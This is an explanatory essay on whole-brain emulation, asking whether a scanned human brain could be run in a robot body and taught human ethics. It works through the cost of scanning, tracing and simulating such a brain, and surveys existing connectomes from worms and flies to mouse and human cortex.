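# Copying a Human Brain into a Robot and Teaching It: Whether It Could Be Done and Whether It Would Have Human Ethics

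## What the proposal is and what it would require

Whole-brain emulation is a proposal to reproduce a brain in a computer, in enough physical detail that the model behaves as the brain did and for the same internal reasons. Researchers would preserve a brain, scan it, rebuild its wiring in software and run the result. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field's methods and results, estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal.

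Under a more ambitious proposal, engineers would reproduce a human brain and then connect it to a body, either a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world, so that it could see, hear, touch and move. Teachers would then train it the way people train one another, by showing it what to do, correcting it and letting it experience the results of its actions.

The hope behind the proposal is that a machine with a human brain and a human upbringing would have human ethics. Zanichelli and colleagues list a version of this hope among the motives for the field, writing that an AI system built like a human brain might be easier to align with human values. Maximilian Schons, the physician who led their survey, says in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he took up the subject for this reason, but that the speed of AI development has since made him less certain of it. *Will whole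 brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo, considers a related hope, that emulations could supply large amounts of trusted human thinking during a critical period.

### An adult copy and a raised emulation

The brain could come from a grown person or from the start of life, and the choice changes what training means.

An adult copy is an emulation made from a scan of a particular adult's brain. If the scan and the model were good enough, it would start up with that person's memories, language, habits and moral views. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) takes as its working assumption that the emulation inherits the individual's traits, then changes separately through its own experience. Training would mostly mean getting it used to a body. A robot's arm differs in length, weight and delay from the arm that the brain spent decades learning to move, and even standing still depends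 on a fast exchange between muscles and nerves. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap on which most later work builds, expected that newly started emulations might need time and effort to learn to use unfamiliar bodies. The nearest human comparison is a patient with an artificial limb, although all of the emulation's limbs would be artificial.

A raised emulation starts from an immature brain, or from a generic one that researchers assemble from data on many people. At first it would know almost nothing. Training it would require a whole childhood, in which it learned to focus its eyes, grasp, walk and speak, and then went through years of family, play, school and quarrels. At the speed of a biological brain, this would take about as long as it takes a human child. A faster computer would not help much unless the parents and playmates ran faster too. An infant's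 brain also changes physically as it learns, so the modellers would need to know how a brain grows as well as how it works.

A copy of an adult brain would have its donor's ethics, good or bad, before any teaching began. The ethics of an emulation raised from an infant brain would depend on its teachers and on whatever that brain already contains.

### Where the idea comes from

Alan Turing described something close to the raised emulation in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He guessed that this would take about as much work as educating a human child. He thought the pupil did not need a complete body, and cited Helen Keller as evidence that teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Programmers would write his "child machine" from scratch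 rather than copy a child's brain, because Turing hoped that the infant brain held so little mechanism that they could write something like it. Emulation is an alternative for people who suspect that the infant brain holds a great deal of mechanism that nobody knows how to program.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known description of copying an adult brain. In his scenario, a robot surgeon works down through the brain of a conscious patient. For each layer, it builds a program that matches the behaviour of the tissue, lets the patient compare the two, and then removes the tissue. At the end the skull is empty and the program, now connected to a new body, carries on as the patient. People commonly call this "uploading".

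Sandberg and Bostrom turned the idea into an engineering plan. Their roadmap came from a workshop of specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology, held in Oxford in May 2007, which deliberately left ethics and personal identity aside. The roadmap's central hypothesis is that engineers can emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, if they have a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

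Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge in their roadmap that emulating a brain is feasible only if brains have "scale separation", meaning a level of detail below which a summary of the finer events' effects can replace the events themselves. Computers have such a level, so a program can emulate an old machine's logic without modelling the currents in its chips. In an informal poll, most workshop participants placed the right level for brains somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside each neuron.

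The roadmap also ranks degrees of success. A "species generic" emulation has the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of a human. An "individual" emulation resembles one brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. The generic standard is the goal for a raised emulation, and the individual standard is the goal for an adult copy. Because the individual standard ranks higher, a model that kept a person's memories but could not learn anything new would arguably meet neither.

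Dmitry Itskov, a Russian entrepreneur, founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011. It planned to put a living human brain in a robot body by about 2025, put a human personality in an artificial brain by about 2035, and create a hologram-like body by 2045. The 2025 date has passed, and no one has transplanted a living human brain into a robot body.

### Neurons, synapses and how they change

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. Each neuron gathers electrical input from other cells, and when its voltage passes a threshold, it sends a brief pulse, called a spike, along a fibre to other neurons. The simplest models that produce spikes, called point neurons, reduce each neuron to a single voltage with a threshold. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments, each with its own voltage and chemistry.

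A synapse is the junction where one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical across a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres. The strength of this influence is the synapse's weight, which a computer model represents as a number. A spike at a synapse with a large positive weight pushes the receiving neuron strongly towards firing, while a spike at one with a negative weight makes it less likely to fire.

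A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Researchers make nearly all connectomes with electron microscopes, which reveal little about the molecules at a synapse. The strength of the synapse depends on those molecules.

Plasticity is the set of changes in synapses and wiring through which a brain learns. Some fade within seconds and some last for life, and over years neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. To learn, a model needs update rules, which are equations for how each synapse changes with activity and chemistry. Without them it is a frozen-weight model, which can respond to the world but not learn from it. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that in simple models the equations for firing and the equations for changing weights can run separately. In realistic synapses, voltage, calcium and conductance affect one another so closely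 that the equations are hard to separate. Building a brain that only responds and adding learning later may therefore be harder than it sounds.

A neuromodulator is a chemical, such as dopamine, that changes the way many neurons respond and learn. An ordinary synapse passes a signal from one cell to the next, while a neuromodulator can change the behaviour of a whole region at once. Reward, fear and fatigue work partly through these chemicals. A model that copied a person's wiring but left them out might respond to praise or punishment in a way no person would.

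### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, two words that people often use interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that cause them. An emulation matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal processes, at some chosen level of detail.

The distinction goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom, who also give it a mathematical form. Write x(t) for the state of the brain at moment t, I for what comes in through the senses and O for what goes out to the muscles. One rule gives the next state and another gives the output:

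x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

The computer model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if its output stays within some tolerance of the brain's when both have nearly the same starting point and the same input. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Taken strictly, this definition would probably rule out brains altogether. Even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny initial differences between the model and the original can grow until their outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The model would then do something the original might have done, though perhaps not what the original actually did.

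Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly because they are on the page. But a diary contains far less information than the diarist's brain, and many different inner states could have led to the same text. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the actual trace of the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a language model could repeat the moral opinions that the diarist wrote down, but the proposal depends on reproducing whatever in the diarist produced those opinions, so that it would still operate in situations the diary doesn't cover.

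Definitions differ on how much of a brain a model must contain to count as an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli and colleagues), the website of the finished survey, sets out five conditions for a "minimal brain emulation". *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) uses a stricter working definition, the "biologically faithful" emulation.

| | Minimal brain emulation | Biologically faithful emulation |
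|---|---|---|
| Coverage | approximately all neurons | all neurons |
| Wiring | accurate connectome at the level of synapses | verified wiring diagram |
| Cells | diversity of cell types | diverse neurons and non-neural cells |
| Neuron model | at least point neurons | detailed neurons with many compartments |
| Timing | timescale of spikes | milliseconds |
| Plasticity | no condition | full growth and pruning of connections |
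| Neuromodulators | no condition | interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | no condition | virtual body |

The preprint set the threshold for "approximately all" of a brain at 90% of the neurons, and the finished edition raised it to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A model can meet the minimal standard and still predict the brain's behaviour badly.

The last three rows matter most for the three-step proposal. A minimal brain emulation could have frozen weights and no dopamine. It would still meet the definition of an emulation, but schooling would not change it.

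### The chain of prerequisites

Sandberg and Bostrom grouped the necessary capabilities into scanning, translation into a software model, and simulation, which included a virtual or robotic body. A project that also teaches the copy would have to preserve the brain, scan it, reconstruct its structure, infer how its parts function, run the model, give it a body, make it able to learn, teach it, and verify the result.

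Technicians first treat a dead brain with chemicals that preserve its structure. They then cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one. Software aligns the pictures and traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct the places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. The procedure destroys the tissue, so an adult's brain could be copied only after the donor had died, and starting from an infant's brain would require the brains of infants who had died.

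The finished map shows the brain's structure at one moment, and researchers would have to infer from it how strongly each synapse acts and how each neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues call this inference from structure to function an unsolved problem. Recordings from living brains help, but several different model settings often fit the recorded activity equally well, and experimenters have to stimulate or silence particular neurons to choose between them. In a human brain they can record only a tiny fraction of the cells, so a human emulation would depend almost entirely on inference from structure.

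Running the model means applying its equations repeatedly in very small time steps, and the computing power needed depends on the level of detail. Embodying it means turning light, sound and touch into signals on the right nerves, supplying hormones and other chemical signals from the body, and turning the brain's output into movement. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body, which supplies enough of the right signals for the emulation to act, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. They thought early emulations could manage with an adequate body, but allowed that an emulated human's long-term well-being might require a convincing environment, and a childhood is long enough for that to matter.

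The emulation would also need rules for updating its synapses as it learns. Zanichelli and colleagues grade the learning of brain models on a scale that runs from none, through seconds and days, to years. An adult copy that had to master a new body would need learning that works over at least days, and an emulation raised from childhood would need learning that works over years. Errors could compound, because every change in a synapse alters the activity that drives the next change. A rule that looks right over an hour of simulated time might still produce a very strange mind after ten years. Raising an emulation would also require people willing to spend years teaching it.

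The two kinds of emulation would need different checks. People who knew the donor could question an adult copy and look for mistakes. A raised emulation has no original, so its makers could only compare it with children in general, who vary a great deal. For animals, Sandberg and Bostrom propose training the animal, scanning it, and seeing whether the emulation still gives the trained response. Almost no agreed tests exist yet, and *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* calls for a minimum set of standardized ones. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, generates synthetic brains whose workings it knows in full, so that researchers can check their reconstruction methods against them.

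Nobody has completed this chain for any animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Researchers have since mapped the whole brain of the fruit fly, and models of both animals reproduce some of their behaviours. Yet according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025), no one has recorded the full brain of any organism at the resolution of single cells. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten dimensions and found none that did well on all of them. Most leave out neuromodulation, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*. Schons adds that every current model fails the "embodied Turing test", in which an observer tries to tell the model's virtual body from a recording of the real animal. In *How far are we from human brain simulation*, written for the Allen Institute, a neuroscience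 centre, Muir (2026) suggested that a small animal's brain function might be re-created within the next several years.

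## Calculations of what scanning and running a human brain would take

Nobody has scanned or run a whole human brain, so the requirements have to be calculated from the brain's size and the speed of existing machines. Zanichelli and colleagues give an adult brain's volume as 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, and 1,200 is a reasonable middle value. The count of about 86 billion neurons is fairly secure, but estimates of the number of synapses run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The most precise synapse counts cover only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which has about 164 trillion. A working figure of 170 trillion for the whole brain therefore leaves almost nothing for the other regions, and any requirement calculated from it could be several times too low.

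### The size of the scan

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the gap at a synapse is narrower still. To follow the fibres and find the synapses, a microscope has to record the tissue in voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, about 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. At 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre of tissue is 100,000 voxels along each edge and contains 10^15 in total. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres (1.2 million cubic millimetres) therefore contains about 1.2 × 10^21 voxels.

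At two bytes per voxel, the images would fill 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion terabytes. This agrees with the 2 to 2.8 zettabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues calculate for a range of brain volumes. A real scan of a fragment of human cortex slightly larger than a cubic millimetre provides a rough check. Its images took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), which scales to about 1.6 zettabytes for a whole brain. For comparison, the survey cites an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025.

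The total depends heavily on resolution. Voxels of 25 nanometres would cut it almost sixteenfold, but they are coarser than connectome researchers normally want. Compression looks more promising, because existing software can shrink electron microscope images 128-fold and still leave them good enough for tracing neurons. That would bring a human scan down to about 19 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Spread over a year, the compressed images would arrive at about 5 terabits per second. Google has demonstrated more than 2,000 times that rate inside a data centre, so moving the images looks manageable. Recording many molecular labels as well would multiply the data by the number of labels.

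The wiring diagram would take up nearly a million times less space than the raw images. If each synapse takes 16 bytes, enough to identify the receiving neuron and store a few properties, 170 trillion synapses take 2.7 petabytes. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect that people making early scans will have to keep enough of the raw data to show structures inside the cells, because nobody yet knows which details an emulation requires.

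### Microscopes, years and dollars

The fastest electron microscopes for this work split their beam into 91 smaller beams. They can record 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but average only 100 to 200 million once downtime and sample changes are included. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres has 5 × 10^17 voxels at 10 nanometres. (Zanichelli and colleagues give 5 × 10^11 at one point, but their total of one exabyte requires the larger number.) At 200 million voxels per second, one machine would take 80 years to scan it, or twenty machines four years. This is a projection, and nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution.

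A human brain is 2,400 times larger than a mouse brain, so scanning one would take about 190,000 machine-years at the higher rate and 380,000 at the lower. To finish within a decade, a project would need 19,000 to 38,000 machines. The survey cites a separate estimate of about 30,000 and compares the necessary facility to a modern semiconductor plant. These numbers may be optimistic. One real project set out to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with two such microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues infer from its plans that a whole mouse brain would take 40 to 50 machines five years, about three times as much machine time as their other projection.

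In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain to map its connectome would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, produce 500 petabytes of data and cost $200 million to $300 million, according to Schons's essay for Asimov Press. Multiplying by 2,400 gives $480 billion to $720 billion for a human brain. Equipment prices give a wider range. A microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million, plus about as much again for maintenance over three to five years. If each lasts five years, 190,000 machine-years would require 38,000 microscopes, at a total cost of $38 billion to $760 billion. An hour on such an instrument can cost $1,000 to $5,000 today, and at those rates the total would be $1.7 trillion to $8 trillion.

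Expansion microscopy might be far cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, which makes details too small for an ordinary light microscope large enough to see. Using a method called LICONN, researchers enlarged mouse cortex about sixteenfold in each direction and imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of the original tissue in 6.5 hours. At that pace, one microscope would cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year and take 890,000 years to image a human brain. But their standard microscope records only 17 million voxels per second. Another microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million per second and costs $175,000 to $250,000. If it could image tissue prepared in the LICONN way, one microscope would take about 16,000 years to image a human brain, and enough of them to finish in one year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion.

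| Method | Voxels per second | Machine-years for a human brain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 100–200 million | 190,000–380,000 | in use on small volumes |
| Expansion with a standard light microscope | 17 million | about 890,000 | demonstrated on 0.001 mm³ |
| Expansion with much faster optics | 946 million | about 16,000 | never combined |

The last row of the table is the least certain. Someone would have to build a microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's resolution, and ExA-SPIM currently resolves details of about 250 nanometres, compared with 20 for LICONN. The calculation also leaves out stoppages, which cut an electron microscope's speed to well under a tenth of its burst speed. A similar loss here would raise the estimate from 16,000 machine-years to almost 300,000. The comparison also favours expansion microscopy because LICONN's voxels are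 about 2.4 times larger than the 10-nanometre cubes in the electron microscope calculation.

The $4 billion covers only the microscopes, not technicians, chemicals or buildings. A human brain expanded sixteenfold in each direction would take up about 5 cubic metres. Still, these microscopes each cost much less than an electron microscope, and the method can show particular proteins at the synapses, though often only after repeated rounds of staining and imaging.

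### Tracing the neurons

In the Wellcome estimate, imaging the mouse brain would cost less than correcting the software's mistakes in tracing its neurons. The corrections would add $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues give only a lower bound of $1 billion for the same work.

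Recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, including preparation, scanning and correction. At that price, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. For much of the brain, $100 per neuron is probably too low, because correcting the local branches of a single output fibre from a large neuron in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. But 69 billion of the human neurons are in the cerebellum, packed into a tenth of the brain's volume, and many of those may be easier to map.

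Experts working on the human cortex fragment spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people. No project could hire that many people, so the feasibility of a human connectome depends on automation.

Automation is improving quickly. PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research, reportedly raises proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images, which would cut 300 billion hours to 3.6 billion, or $36 billion at $10 an hour. Schons, in Asimov Press, gives the system's speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a human brain would take 18 billion hours, or $180 billion at the same wage, and a mouse brain about 7.4 million hours, or $74 million. The mouse figure helps to explain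 why Schons now sees a path to a complete mouse map in about five years for $100 million. His path also relies on expansion microscopy and on protein "barcodes", labels that distinguish each neuron from its neighbours, and nobody has used all three methods together on a whole brain.

In their summary of the survey, Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost per neuron will fall to about $1 by 2030, and they put the threshold for a human connectome at $100 billion. Meeting that threshold would mean mapping roughly 86 billion neurons at just over $1 each, a hundredth of the cost per neuron in zebrafish, even though the human brain is much more difficult to map.

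### The arithmetic of running the model

Each time step in a brain model typically covers a tenth of a millisecond, so simulating one second of brain activity takes 10,000 steps. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simplest point neuron needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond, so 86 billion of them need between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 operations per second. A five-compartment neuron that includes the cell's channels for charged atoms needs about 3.5 million operations per second. Simulating all the brain's neurons this way takes 3 × 10^17 operations per second, roughly a hundred to a thousand times more than with point neurons.

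Synapses outnumber neurons by about 2,000 to one, so their equations can matter even more. In the widely used Tsodyks–Markram model, a synapse has a stock of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers. Advancing this model takes about 8 operations per step, or 80,000 per second. For 170 trillion synapses:

1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 8 × 10^4 operations per second ≈ 1.36 × 10^19 operations per second

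Adding the five-compartment neurons brings the total to about 1.4 × 10^19. Synapses account for 98% of this, so going back to point neurons but keeping these synapses would save almost no computation. The survey's figure for a mouse, about 10^14 operations per second, appears to count only the neurons. Including synapses like these, in the human proportion to neurons, would make it about a hundred times higher.

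The kind of synapse that takes the least computation is a fixed weight that acts only when a spike arrives. A whole brain of point neurons with these synapses might run on a few times 10^15 operations per second, thousands of times fewer than the detailed version, but its weights would be frozen, so it couldn't learn. Even the detailed version, at 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, doesn't include lasting learning, because its Tsodyks–Markram synapses change only for seconds at a time.

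Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations per second. Its much higher advertised speeds are for multiplying large, dense grids of numbers, the main calculation in AI models, which is poorly suited to simulating a brain's scattered connections. At 67 trillion per chip, 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second would take about 209,000 chips.

Programmers can avoid most of this work. Many neurons fire only about once a second, so in nearly all of the 10,000 steps nothing happens at a given synapse. The software can leave each synapse alone until a spike arrives, then calculate how it has changed since the last one, which takes about 100 operations. At one spike per second, the synapses then need only 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second, and the neurons' 3 × 10^17 makes up nearly all of the total. About 4,700 chips could do the arithmetic. Real savings would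 be smaller, since chips handle scattered updates inefficiently. The amount of computation now depends largely on the number of compartments, which hardly mattered before.

### Memory and communication

Synapses take up memory even when silent. At 16 bytes each, they need 2.7 petabytes, and the extra variables for lasting plasticity, such as a record of recent activity, would roughly double that. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing three to five petabytes would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips, about ten times as many as the arithmetic requires after the programmers' optimizations.

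The modellers would have to compress the synapse data to bring the number of chips down to between 10,000 and 40,000. Storing most values in 16 bits instead of 32 would reduce the data from 5 petabytes to about 3.5, which would take 44,000 chips. But a 16-bit number holds only about three decimal digits, and learning may work through many changes so small that rounding would erase them. If the variables involved in learning stay at full precision, the total is about 4.5 petabytes and 56,000 chips.

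Deleting the weakest synapses would save more memory. Cutting the total to 2 petabytes would reduce the number of chips needed to 25,000, and cutting it to 1 petabyte would reduce it to 12,500. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still behave properly after this. In an adult copy, the deleted synapses might hold part of the donor's memories, and in a raised emulation they might be connections that later experience would have strengthened. Using newer chips would be a safer way to reduce the count. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 17,400 of them could hold 5 petabytes with nothing deleted.

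At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 H100s would cost $40,000 an hour, so simulating a childhood at normal speed would cost billions of dollars.

Chips also spend time fetching data. If the software reads every synapse at every step, it has to move 27 exabytes per second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second from memory, so this would take 9 million chips, more than forty times the number needed for the arithmetic. Reading synapses only when spikes occur cuts the traffic to about 11 petabytes per second. That would take 3,600 chips reading at full speed, but reads scattered across memory may reach only 10% to 30% of that speed, which would raise the number to between 12,000 and 36,000.

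The chips also have to exchange messages, because a neuron on one chip may connect to neurons on thousands of others. No chip can safely run far ahead while spikes that affect its neurons are still in transit. At the speed of a biological brain, each step allows 100 microseconds for both calculation and messages. With 20,000 chips, each would hold about 4.3 million neurons and need at least 11 microseconds per step to calculate their activity. Running at five times biological speed would allow 20 microseconds per step, which is tight. Running at ten times would allow only 10, which is too short for the calculation alone. Adding chips would shorten the calculation but create more messages.

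Zanichelli and colleagues likewise identify memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. They describe only one simulation with 86 billion neurons in detail. It used a much simpler model, ran on 14,012 graphics chips, and was 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

### Choosing the level of detail

Each of these totals depends on the level of detail chosen for the model. The same multiplication works for any level, but it can't show whether the resulting model would behave like a person. Five compartments per neuron is a defensible choice, since many researchers think that two to five capture most of what matters in many situations. But hundreds of signalling peptides also act on neurons, as do hormones and the brain's non-neural cells, and the computing totals include none of them. Simulations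 that follow individual atoms are far more detailed, but they usually cover less than a few microseconds. Important events in a single ion channel take milliseconds to seconds, so nobody could simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

The choice also affects the scan. Electron microscope images contain very little information about which receptor proteins sit at each synapse. If modellers discovered after the scan that they needed this information, the brain would already be in slices, and for an adult copy there would be no second brain to scan.

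Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better brain models is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. They propose finding out how much detail a model needs by studying animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish. Researchers could measure how much each kind of data improves a model and which structures the model can leave out. They expect such a project to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

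## Brain maps made from preserved tissue

The largest nervous system that anyone has mapped synapse by synapse belongs to a fruit fly. It has 166,691 neurons, and a human brain has about 500,000 times as many. Maps this detailed of mouse and human brains cover only pieces the size of a coarse grain of sand.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

*Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, an early report on one of the visual regions in the fly map, describes how researchers removed the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly, fixed the tissue with chemicals, stained it and cut it into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick. Seven microscopes then imaged the slabs for about a year. In each microscope, an ion beam shaved off a layer a few nanometres deep, an electron beam imaged the fresh surface, and the cycle repeated. The finished images contain 160 trillion voxels and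 cover 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue.

Software then has to follow each neuron through the stack. Google's flood-filling networks, which the fly team used, start at one point inside a cell and spread outwards until they have found every voxel that belongs to it. Small faults matter because neurons are long and thin. At 20 nanometres per slice, an axon (a neuron's output fibre) one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best alignment software now misaligns as few as 0.06% of pairs of neighbouring images. At that rate, the tracing could still go wrong in about 30 places along the axon. A split error cuts a neuron off from some of its real connections, and a merge error gives it connections that belong to another cell.

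People correct these errors by hand, but *Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automating the corrections, calls it intractable to ensure that an entire map of this kind is correct. Teams instead aim for a certain level of completeness, which they often measure as the share of synapses that belong to well-reconstructed neurons.

Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel, is the main alternative to electron microscopy. *Nanoscale Imaging of Biological Tissues*, a review, explains why the swelling doesn't scramble the tissue. Technicians first anchor the molecules of interest to the gel, then use enzymes, or heat and chemicals, to break the tissue's internal links, which would otherwise resist the swelling. When they add water, the anchored molecules move apart but keep their relative positions.

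### Worms, flies and fish

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues in Cambridge published the first connectome, of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986 after years of tracing neurons by hand. They combined images from several worms, so the map describes a typical worm rather than any individual. Biologists have since made about ten more worm connectomes, covering both sexes and five stages of development.

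Almost forty years passed before researchers mapped the next adult animal. In 2024, an online project called FlyWire published a map of a female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The map stops at the neck, but most of the neurons that drive a fly's muscles are in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. A modeller who wanted to connect the brain to a body therefore had to match it with a map of a different fly's cord.

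Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) removed that obstacle by mapping the brain and nerve cord of one male fruit fly together, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*. *Cell* published the map on 3 September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*, from Neuroscience News, reported that *Nature* published a complete map of a female's brain and nerve cord on 8 June 2026.

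Correcting the male map took an estimated 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron. Berg and colleagues believe they found essentially every neuron that could be traced, apart from some cells at the damaged edges of the sample. The map of synapses is less complete. Their software detected 312 million connections, about 82% of which were real, and missed about 19% of the real ones. Only 40.1% of the detected connections have a corrected neuron at both ends, mostly because the tracing left fine twigs on the receiving side disconnected from their neurons. That is about 125 million connections, which matches the figure Januszewski and Jain give for the map.

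Whether this matters depends on how the losses are distributed. If each synapse had an independent 60% chance of being lost, two neurons strongly connected by ten synapses would still appear connected more than 99% of the time, but two neurons weakly connected by a single synapse would appear unconnected 60% of the time. Losing weak connections is probably acceptable in a study of how flies walk. It is harder to accept in a copy of an adult's brain, because nobody knows how much of a person's memory depends on weak connections.

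Fly brains are also unusually alike. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to a cell type in earlier maps, which came from other flies. This similarity makes it easier to build a generic fly from data on several individuals. Nobody has measured how much the detailed wiring of mammal brains varies between individuals of a species, because that would take several complete maps and researchers have yet to finish one. The amount of variation would matter for a raised emulation built from many people's data.

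Larval zebrafish are the vertebrates most likely to be mapped next, because their brains are tiny and transparent. Several teams have imaged the whole brain finely enough to see synapses, and proofreading continues. Januszewski and Jain describe one dataset that adds the neurons' molecular types and another, Fish Fire&Wire, that combines wiring with activity recordings from the same larva. The second kind of data is rare, and modellers need it to learn how structure relates to function.

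### A cubic millimetre of mouse and of human

| Tissue | Neurons | Published | Hand-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | 1986 | all, traced by hand |
| Female fly, brain | about 140,000 | 2024 | essentially all |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 2025 preprint, 2026 in *Cell* | essentially all |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | about 120,000 | 2025 | about 1,700 |
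| Human, about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | about 16,000 | 2024 | 104 at first release |

The mouse sample comes from a consortium called MICrONS, which also recorded neural activity in the same piece of cortex while the mouse was alive. The sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and software detected 523 million synapses in it.

Surgeons removed the human sample from a woman's temporal lobe during an operation for epilepsy. Jain (2024) announced the map in *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. The sample measures 1.05 cubic millimetres and an average brain measures 1.2 million, so the sample is about 0.00009% of a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the share as 0.00007% in some places, which is about right for a large brain, and as 0.000001% in another, which is roughly ninety times too small. The sample's share of the brain's neurons is smaller still,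 about one in five million, because most human neurons are in the cerebellum, which the sample doesn't include.

The obvious next target is the mouse brain. BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, aims to map all of it, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. The programme funded two Harvard-led teams to image 10 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus as a trial for the whole brain. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported that those teams then lost their federal money. The Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* describes another project, which plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres in fine detail and a whole hemisphere at a resolution of 120 nanometres. The hemisphere images would be too coarse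 to follow the thinnest axons, which are less than half a voxel wide.

Januszewski and Rieger wrote in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (April 2026) that Google had recently started work on a small section of mouse brain, and that whole mammalian brains remained far out of reach. Forrest Collman, a neuroscientist who worked on MICrONS, told The New York Times (2025) that some of the barriers to mapping a whole mouse brain were beginning to fall. He said of the human brain, "We are not going there anytime soon."

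Imaging a whole human brain is feasible only at lower resolution. The SYNAPSE collaboration, which links about ten X-ray facilities, plans to image one at 300 nanometres. The images would show where the cells are and where the large bundles of fibres run, but not individual synapses.

### What automation and barcodes changed

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million for the whole animal. Mapping a zebrafish neuron costs about $100, 165 times less, mostly because software has replaced human tracing. But this compares a worm with a baby fish, and the heavily branched neurons of mouse cortex still cost several times more to map than the fish's.

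Google's PATHFINDER is designed for the cells that are expensive to proofread. Older programs join fragments based largely on the place where they meet. PATHFINDER generates many possible ways to assemble the fragments, then uses a second model to check whether each resulting shape resembles a real neuron. In a test on mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors in tracing axons as the best earlier system. It could make proofreading up to 84 times faster, compared with an estimate of how long a whole mouse brain would have taken, since nobody has proofread one.

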